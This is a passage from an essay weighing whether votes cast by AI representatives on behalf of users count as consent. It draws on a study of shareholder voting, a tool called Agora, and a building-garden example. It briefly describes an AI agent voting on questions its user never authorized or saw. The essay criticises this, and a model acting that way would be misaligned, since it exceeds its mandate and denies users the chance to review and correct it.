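The best argument for counting these votes is that many people currently have no say. Fund managers, for example, usually vote on behalf of the people whose money they invest. Fulay, Demir and colleagues report in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) that when the investment company Vanguard let investors choose a voting policy, only 2% of those eligible did so. An AI that has asked an investor about climate policy may represent them better than a manager who has never asked them anything. People already let others vote for them in many settings, and we don't usually say they haven't consented.

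But those people have normally authorized someone to act and can hold that person to account. Low and Duys acknowledge that predicting someone's preference is very different from having a mandate to act for them. If an agent votes on a topic its user has never discussed, its vote is a forecast of what the user would say. Even if the forecast is accurate, the user hasn't agreed to anything. Habermolt's low revision rate isn't good evidence of consent either, because a user who approves of a vote and one who never saw it would both leave it unrevised.

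People also learn by arguing and may lose interest if an agent does it for them. In *Agora* (2026), people instead use AI to practice finding consensus themselves. They change a policy proposal, and the system predicts how support for it would shift among people who gave their views in interviews.

A representative's vote comes much closer to consent if the user has authorized it to vote on that kind of question, sees the vote before it takes effect, and can easily change it. Without those conditions, a group should treat the votes as a poll. In the 40-household building, a result of 32 to 8 for the garden would still be a majority if 11 of the yes votes were wrong. The building could reasonably announce the plan and give residents a week to object. If the result were 21 to 19, a single wrong vote could hide a tie, and the residents should cast their own votes.
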